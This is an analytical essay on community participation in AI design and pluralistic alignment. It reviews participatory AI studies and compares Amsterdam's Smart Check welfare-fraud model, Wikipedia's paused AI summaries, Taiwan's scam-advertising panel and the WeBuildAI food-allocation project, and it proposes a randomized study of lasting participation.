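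Translating safety rules only partly adapts them to another culture. In *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse*, Zaghouani (2026) gives the example of *demokaraasi*, a word that Wolof speakers in Senegal use more for solidarity and collective security than for choosing between candidates. Zaghouani also reports that people systematically disagree when they apply hate speech labels designed in one culture to another. Local speakers have to write and check the examples themselves.

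Open weights are more useful in this case than in the others, because a local team can add safety examples in its own language without waiting for a company that sees no profit in adding them. Families can help by describing how people there express despair. A council with authority could refuse to launch the chatbot until it passed the same safety tests in the minority language as in English, which neither of the other approaches can guarantee.

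### Asking under-represented groups first

Ordinary public consultation gives small groups little influence over the result. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind published an alternative called STELA. They held discussions with four historically under-represented groups in the United States, showed participants examples of language models' writing, and drew rules for a model's behaviour from their responses. Reacting to real answers helped people express norms they might not have thought to state in a survey. In Collective Constitutional AI, by contrast, a small group's statement needed wide support from the other participants to become a rule.

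STELA's participants all lived in one country, and the researchers turned their comments into rules. In the 2026 project Re3Culture, members of four Asian communities wrote the rules themselves. However, Yao and colleagues recruited them by nationality, even though groups within a culture differed nearly as much as the cultures did. The clinic would do better to choose participants as STELA did, have them write the rules themselves as in Re3Culture, and ask young women, recent migrants and religious minorities to write theirs separately before anyone combines them.

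### One model for several communities

Combining the rules is difficult even when everyone has had a say. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) argues that if communities disagree, even a model that pursued its objective perfectly could not suit them all. The hope in *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) is for a "global overlapping consensus", a set of principles that people could accept for different reasons. Such a consensus might cover honesty and cruelty, but probably not who should hear a diagnosis first.

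People could vote on what remains. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) asks whether such a vote should represent individuals or states. A stateless people of two million would have no vote if states voted, and about 0.025% of the votes if all eight billion people in the world did. Neither system would give it any real influence over a model it shares with everyone else.

A developer could build a model that accommodates several sets of values. Taylor Sorensen and colleagues described three such designs in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An "Overton" model, named after the range of views a society considers acceptable, presents all the reasonable answers. A "steerable" model adopts whichever perspective someone specifies. A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would. Sorensen's team also found evidence that standard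 preference training can make models worse at matching a population's spread of opinion.

The designs behave very differently when some people hold a norm that harms others. Suppose 30% of adults in a region think a husband may read his wife's private messages, and a husband asks the chatbot whether he should.

| Design | What the chatbot does | Who or what decides whether he gets approval |
|---|---|---|
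| Overton | Presents his view beside others, if it counts as reasonable | Whoever defines "reasonable" |
| Steerable | Approves, if set to a perspective that permits it | Whoever chooses the setting |
| Distributional | Approves in about 30 of 100 such conversations | Chance, weighted by local opinion |

The wife has no part in any of these decisions. The steerable design is the most dangerous for her if her husband controls the setting, and the distributional one leaves her outcome to chance. The Overton design does better only if someone has already excluded his view as unreasonable, which has to be decided outside the design. Bao and colleagues would first apply fixed limits on safety, law and privacy, including the wife's privacy, and only then let the model present several positions, adapt to a legitimate local context or refer the question to the people involved.

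For other disagreements, the steerable design works best. In some Aboriginal Australian communities, people avoid speaking the name of someone who has recently died, whereas a family elsewhere may find comfort in hearing it. An Overton model that mentioned the name while explaining both customs would break one of them. A distributional model would say the name to some mourners who could not bear to hear it. A steerable model could follow each family's custom without harming anyone else, provided the mourners themselves chose the setting.

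## Does participation change AI systems, and does it last?

Even if the clinic chose its participants well and let young women and religious minorities write their own rules, the contractor could still ignore those rules and install the chatbot it had already planned. Advocates of participation claim that community input changes what developers build, and some also claim that communities can keep changing it after launch. Researchers have some evidence on the first claim and very little on the second.

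### What reviews of participatory projects found

Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) produced the best-known count of participatory AI projects, *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*. They collected 80 research papers on AI systems designed with participatory methods, in fields such as education, healthcare and public services. They coded how much say participants had in each project and interviewed 12 of the papers' authors.

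All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example how the system explained its results. Only eight let them influence the model, such as which features it used or what score would trigger a decision. Eight involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose. None let participants decide against using AI, because the researchers had defined the work as an AI project before they invited anyone. If the clinic followed this pattern, families could comment on the chatbot's menus but could not propose that a nurse give the diagnosis instead.

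Contact was usually brief. Sixty-eight of the projects gathered people's preferences or values through methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play, and 57 of those did it only once. Three projects kept community members involved from beginning to end. Project leaders picked the participants in 74 cases. One interviewee's team had started with whoever was easy to contact, and the interviewee admitted that it had left out the people it most wanted to benefit. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how such projects recruit, found a similar imbalance. Of the papers it examined, 24 involved people who use a system's decisions and 14 involved people subject to those decisions.

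Research papers are an incomplete record, since a charity that works closely with its users may never publish, but other reviews have reached similar conclusions. *Co-Producing AI* (2025) reports that most projects consult people during a single phase, while experts keep control of defining the problem, deploying the system and governing it afterwards. A 2023 study described by Elmqvist and colleagues placed recent projects on Arnstein's ladder and found that most informed or consulted people.

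*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) catalogued 131 projects and classed 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design, 22 as participatory governance and only six as public consultation. These figures look far more encouraging than those of Delgado and colleagues, but they do not show that participation deepened between 2023 and 2026, because the two collections used different criteria. Mushkani included a project only if public documents showed some mechanism through which affected people or frontline staff could influence decisions, which excludes much of what Delgado and colleagues counted. Mushkani also searched mainly in English and German, and half the projects are in North America or Europe.

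The collection is more useful for showing at which stages people have influence. Participants helped formulate the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72, but they helped train the model in only 16 and develop it in nine. Even in projects selected for giving people influence, engineers mostly built the model without them.

Mushkani's data on 131 projects provide little evidence of how long the influence of participation lasts. Mushkani lists 79 projects as active and gives an end year for only 29. Since 96 of the projects began in 2021 or later, many are too recent for us to know whether participation continues after the first grant ends or the management first changes.

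### Participation-washing

Some critics think a weak participatory process can be worse than none. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned of "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses the language of inclusion but gives the people it invites little power. They described the same problem in other fields. Development agencies have sought local people's participation to overcome resistance to the agencies' schemes. Some cities require a public workshop before they grant a building permit, so developers hold the workshop and ignore what residents say.

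Sloane and colleagues also point out that most people who participate in AI do so as workers, often without knowing it. Someone who picks out photographs to prove she is human may be labelling images for a company's next model. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent to such work and pay for it. They would design each consultation for its setting, and they reserve the word "justice" for long partnerships that benefit both sides.

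Their explanation for the problem is largely economic. A software company profits by selling the same product in new places at little extra cost, and consulting people in each place adds to that cost. The company therefore has a reason to hold workshops while designing the product and then stop. A health chatbot that families in one country helped design may reach the clinic's region with a reputation for being participatory, although nobody there took part.

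The charge of participation-washing can be too broad. If the clinic tells families that it will read their comments and then make its own decision, it is consulting them honestly, and they can decide whether to spend an evening commenting. Participation-washing begins when the clinic tells the health ministry that the families approved. Sloane and colleagues argue from examples and do not estimate how often this happens. According to the OECD essay on participation over a system's lifecycle, every major AI laboratory now runs some kind of public consultation, so the temptation to overstate public approval has probably grown since they wrote.

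### Why general-purpose models are hard to reach

Most of the projects in these reviews involved a system built for one task, whereas today's chatbots usually run on general-purpose foundation models. *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* (Suresh, Tseng and colleagues, 2024) examined how developers had sought outside input on these models, including ratings of answers, publicly written rules, and red teaming, in which outsiders try to make a model misbehave. Participants could suggest adjustments to a model but could not decide whether to build it, what data to train it on or where to use it. Suresh and colleagues call this limit the "participatory ceiling".

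One of the two causes they give is that a few companies control the data and computing and have little reason to share power. These companies answer to shareholders, often deny liability for what customers do with their models, and may fear that a community board would publicly criticise them.

The other cause would remain even if a government or an open-source community were in charge. Participation relies on what people know about a particular place, but a foundation model is supposed to work everywhere. A teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring program in her own classroom. If a developer asks her whether an AI should value respect above clarity, she has to imagine situations she may never encounter, and her experience helps much less.

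Public input can change how a model behaves, as it did for a small model in Anthropic's 2023 experiment with publicly written rules. The ceiling limits what any one community can get from a model that it shares with the rest of the world. The main obstacle is not the number of participants. Elmqvist and colleagues cite a project in which contributors, some without formal training, helped build translation systems for more than 30 African languages. The project was large, but each contributor worked on a language she knew and could tell a good translation from a bad one.

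Suresh and colleagues propose a "subfloor", a layer between the foundation model and the finished product. In healthcare, patient groups could pool recordings of different dialects, fine-tune a shared speech model on them and test it for known harms, such as bias in judging pain. Each hospital would then decide with its patients whether to use the model. A federation of clinics in the minority-language region could do the same, so that each clinic would not have to test medical advice itself and could leave the discussion of elders and diagnoses to its families.

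This is a sensible division of labour, but Suresh and colleagues illustrate it with hypothetical cases. They also accept that a fine-tuned model inherits the faults of its base model. The federation would also need funding. They suggest that charities, unions or local governments could own the middle layer, but few of these have much money to spare.

### Four attempts compared

Four well-known cases show what participants achieved with different kinds of power. In two, an institution wanted to introduce an AI tool and the people it would affect objected. In the third, residents of Taiwan discussed what to do about fraudulent advertisements, many of them made with AI. In the fourth, a 2019 research project called WeBuildAI, people who donate, deliver and receive surplus food in Pittsburgh built the rule for allocating it.

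| | Smart Check, Amsterdam | AI summaries, Wikipedia | Scam advertising, Taiwan | WeBuildAI, Pittsburgh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who took part | 15 benefit recipients, advocates and others | Volunteer editors | 447 residents | Donors, volunteers, charities and staff |
| Their power | To advise the city | To object, and to stop working | To recommend laws | To build the rule and weight each group's views |
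| What changed | The city used fewer variables and dropped age | The Wikimedia Foundation paused the trial | Parliament passed new laws | Researchers produced a shared ranking rule |
| What happened next | The city ran a pilot, ended it, and later replaced the council | The Foundation could still revive the idea | The laws outlasted the panel | Researchers tested the rule on past donations |

### Amsterdam's welfare applicants

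Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, its tool for choosing which welfare applications to investigate, in 2019. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city first presented the plan to the Participation Council in the autumn of 2021. The council's members remained unpersuaded after two more meetings and stopped taking part. They argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte had all approved the project.

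The council's advice changed the fraud model, but its members had wanted to discuss other problems. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, and other advocates thought the city should deal with the rising cost of living and the endless paperwork. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights campaigner who informally advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to benefits but had not applied. The city had asked for views on the fraud model, so the council could only improve that model.

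Amsterdam was unusually open about its work. It gave journalists the model's code and ran their tests on its own data, which privacy law prevented it from handing over. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* used the results to show how much depended on the city's definition of fairness. These are the figures for the first version of the model:

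| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share whom the model flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| Share whom the model wrongly flagged | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| Errors among those it flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% |

The model was unfair to foreigners by the second row, because they were more likely to face a needless investigation, and unfair to Dutch applicants by the third, because a flag against one of them was more likely to be a mistake. Each figure in the third row is the second divided by the first (13.70 / 34.58 = 39.6%). When two groups differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, narrowing one of these gaps tends to widen another. The city chose to equalise the figures in the second row because a needless investigation does harm. That choice is defensible, but statistics can't settle it, and welfare applicants know more than data scientists about what an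 investigation is like.

The city then adjusted the weight of different cases in the training data, which nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants in tests. In the live pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 applications, the model was biased again, this time against Dutch applicants, and was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The responsible official stopped the pilot in November 2023, 20 months after the council asked the city to stop.

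Van der Vliet said the danger of discrimination was "precisely one of the reasons" for the council's objection. With a veto, the council could have spared applicants the pilot and saved part of the roughly €535,000 that the city estimates it spent. But ending the project early might also have prevented the city from testing its caseworkers for bias, which it did while developing the model. The ordinary democratic route worked no better, because elected city councillors heard about the pilot only in the month it was due to start.

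Within weeks of ending the pilot, the city's executive proposed abolishing the Participation Council, and the elected councillors agreed in January 2024. The official notice, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Intrekking van de Verordening Participatieraad Amsterdam* (2024), cites an evaluation that found the arrangement was not working properly. The notice does not mention Smart Check, and there is no evidence that the Participation Council's opposition led to its abolition.

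Welfare recipients then had no standing council for a year, although the city promised to consult organisations that represented them. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025) created a new council of six to twelve members, whom the executive appoints. The executive must consider their advice if it arrives on time, but may reject it. Former members of the old council cannot join, and the stated reason is to give other people a turn. In October 2025 the city opened some seats to people who have never claimed benefits but whom the executive considers knowledgeable. It aims to keep at least six seats for recipients and their organisations (Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijziging van de Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025)).

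Some of these changes may produce better advice, because the new council has more staff support and a wider range of members. But the people who spent months learning how to question a welfare algorithm cannot sit on the body that would examine the next one. Open Research Amsterdam, the city's research platform, includes Smart Check in *Use cases of citizen participation on AI in Amsterdam*. The page credits the council with "valuable input" but leaves out that the council asked the city to stop. Whether or not it was intended, this omission is close to what Sloane and colleagues warned about.

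### Wikipedia's editors

Wikipedia's editors got a faster result in June 2025. The Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts the encyclopedia, announced a two-week trial of AI-written summaries at the top of some articles on the mobile site. It paused the trial after editors reacted with overwhelming hostility, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Pauses AI-Generated Summaries After Editor Backlash*. One editor predicted "immediate and irreversible harm" to Wikipedia's reputation as a serious source.

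The Foundation had consulted some editors before acting. Whitwam (2025), in *“Yuck”: Wikipedia pauses AI summaries after editor revolt*, traces the idea to a 2024 conference where these editors discussed AI with staff and saw promise in it. They evidently did not speak for the thousands of editors who did not attend. A developer that consults a dozen willing people from the clinic's region could make the same mistake.

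The editors had power mainly because volunteers write and maintain Wikipedia, and the Foundation would be in serious trouble if many of them left. Welfare applicants cannot put similar pressure on a city, because they need its money more than it needs their applications. At the clinic, the nurses might be able to stop an unpopular chatbot by refusing to use it, but the patients probably could not.

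The readers whom the summaries were supposed to help had even less influence. The Foundation told 404 Media that it wanted to make complex articles easier for people with different reading levels. Readers who struggle with a technical article are unlikely to join a discussion among editors, and some of them might have welcomed a summary. The editors may still have been right about accuracy, but their victory was a victory for only part of the community that the encyclopedia affects. The summaries came from Aya, an open-weight model, but its openness made no difference to either group because the dispute was over how the Foundation would use it.

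### Taiwan's panel on scam advertising

In 2024 many people in Taiwan saw advertisements in which AI-generated celebrities offered investment advice. Audrey Tang, then digital minister, recounts in AI Frontiers that the government sent 200,000 text messages to random numbers asking what the country should do. The 447 people who took part matched the population by age, education, region and occupation, and deliberated in groups of ten. Since only about one person took part for every 450 messages sent, the participants may still have been more interested in politics, or angrier about fraud, than the rest of the population.

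Tang reports that new laws won unanimous support in parliament within months and that by 2025 "the scam ads were gone". Tang helped run the process and now promotes it abroad, so the second claim in particular needs support from someone else, such as police records or an independent sample of advertisements from before and after the laws. Even a steep fall in scam ads would mostly be evidence that the laws worked. Scammers might also have moved to private messages, which a count of advertisements would miss.

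It is unclear whether the panel led to the laws. By Tang's account, fraud had already cost millions of people money, and that pressure might have made parliament act anyway. The unanimous vote could mean that the panel had found common ground among people who disagreed, but it could equally mean that hardly anyone had opposed the laws in the first place. A proposal that the parties disagreed on before the panel met and agreed on afterwards would be much better evidence of the panel's influence.

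The Taiwanese approach has an advantage over the other three, because a law still binds companies after the participants go home. A panel that meets once can have a lasting effect if a legislature adopts its proposals. But the panel's members have no continuing power to say that the law has stopped working or that scammers have found a way around it.

### WeBuildAI's allocation rule

WeBuildAI gave participants more control over an algorithm than any other case did. Min Kyung Lee and colleagues worked with a non-profit organisation that collects surplus food and decides which charity receives each donation. Donors, the volunteers who drive the food across the city, and charities in poor districts care about different things.

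Each participant either wrote a scoring rule or compared pairs of imaginary charities so that a program could learn their priorities. Both methods produced a small model of the participant. When a donation came in, each model would rank the charities, and the system would combine the rankings using a Borda count, a voting method that gives each charity points according to its rank. Participants also helped decide how much each group's rankings should count.

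For example, suppose five models rank three charities, with two points for first place, one for second and none for third. Three models prefer A, then B, then C. The other two prefer B, then C, then A. A gets six points (3 × 2), B gets seven (3 × 1 + 2 × 2) and C gets two. B wins because no model ranks it last, even though most rank A first. The method therefore favours options that most people can accept, much as bridging-based ranking does.

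Lee's team reported that participants felt confident that their models represented their beliefs. When the team applied the combined rule to past donations, it distributed food better than staff had, and the exercise exposed inconsistencies in staff decisions. But a test on past donations shows only where the rule would have sent the food, not whether families ate better. The test also compared the rule only with the staff's earlier choices, so an expert working alone might have written a rule that did just as well, though participants might have found it less fair.

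A model of someone's priorities can also go out of date. A volunteer who loses her car will want shorter trips, but her model will keep accepting long ones until someone updates it. Delgado and colleagues call such substitutes "proxies for participation". One of their interviewees defended the method by saying that nobody can vote on 100 allocations a day. A proxy is reasonable for frequent, similar decisions where one error does limited damage. The clinic should not use one to decide whether its chatbot may tell a mother about her daughter's questions, because that decision rarely comes up and people can make it themselves.

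### Cost, speed and drop-out

Hardly anyone publishes what participation costs. Amsterdam's €535,000 covers the whole Smart Check project, and the three meetings with the Participation Council can only have been a small part of that. The people Delgado and colleagues interviewed talked more about time than money. One said, "When I say participatory, I mean two hours," but thought this was still better than nothing. Company employees had to justify the work in terms of their managers' targets. Academics had to publish quickly, and some had to fit a project into a single semester.

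Funding also determines when participation ends. One academic had started a multi-year project hoping to find outside funding later, and Delgado and colleagues note that such hopes often fail and leave participants stranded. The system may keep running without them, because agencies usually budget for the upkeep of a tool they have bought but seldom for its council. The OECD essay therefore recommends paying for governance from the operating budget. It adds that evaluators of failed pilots rarely separate technical causes from governance failures, so nobody knows how many projects collapsed because their councils stopped meeting.

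Participation can be quick. The Wikipedia trial was on hold within days of the editors' protest, and the Taiwanese laws took months. Amsterdam's new advisory council has six weeks to answer a request and can extend the deadline once by up to four weeks. Ten weeks would have been a minor delay for Smart Check, which took four years to reach its pilot, but would be a serious one for a chatbot whose supplier releases a new version every two months.

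Researchers know least about fatigue and drop-out. Only 18 of Delgado's 80 projects involved the same participants more than once, and the rest could not show whether people would have come back. Attendance records also don't show why people leave. The Participation Council's members left in protest, but on an attendance sheet their withdrawal would look like fatigue. Amsterdam has tried to reduce the work for their successors by having city staff take the minutes and write up the advice as the members wish. This should help members who have jobs or are ill, but it also makes the council depend on the city to write up its criticism of the city.

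### A study that could settle more

The four cases became well known because something dramatic happened. Journalists are unlikely to write about a council that quietly persuades a hospital to fix its chatbot, and just as unlikely to hear of one that a hospital ignores. Researchers who choose cases after learning how they ended cannot tell how common either outcome is.

The cases also lack good comparisons. No similar city built Smart Check without a council, and no second group of Taiwanese legislators took up the same problem without a panel. It is unclear whether the city could even compare Smart Check directly with the earlier human screening. The Pulitzer Center describes a person reviewing each application alongside the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports says that the model fully replaced the old screening and that the city therefore could not compare the two directly.

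A public funder could do better by enrolling 90 AI projects before they began, so that those that later failed would be included. Each team would first deposit a sealed plan listing the features it expected to build and the changes it already intended to make. Researchers would then log every request from participants, but give them no credit for changes that were already in the plan. Outside judges who did not know where a request came from would rate how much it mattered, so that removing age from a fraud model would count for more than moving a button.

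To test whether influence lasts, the funder would randomly split the projects into two groups of 45. After launch, each project in the first group would receive three years of funding for a standing council with power over major changes. Each project in the second would receive the same amount for technical upkeep. Researchers would return after one, three and five years, with the last visit two years after this funding ended. If half the projects with councils made an important change at the request of affected people in the fifth year, compared with a fifth of the others, the standard error of the 30-point difference would be about 9.5 points (the square root of 0.5 × 0.5 / 45 + 0.2 × 0.8 / 45). A difference that large would be unlikely to be due to chance.

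The researchers would also have to interview people who had never sat on a council, such as welfare applicants and patients' daughters, about how the system treated them, because a council could survive for five years and win many changes that suited only its members. If most councils stopped meeting once the funding ended, and developers then returned the systems to their original plans, the funder would know it had to pay for governance for as long as it paid for the software.
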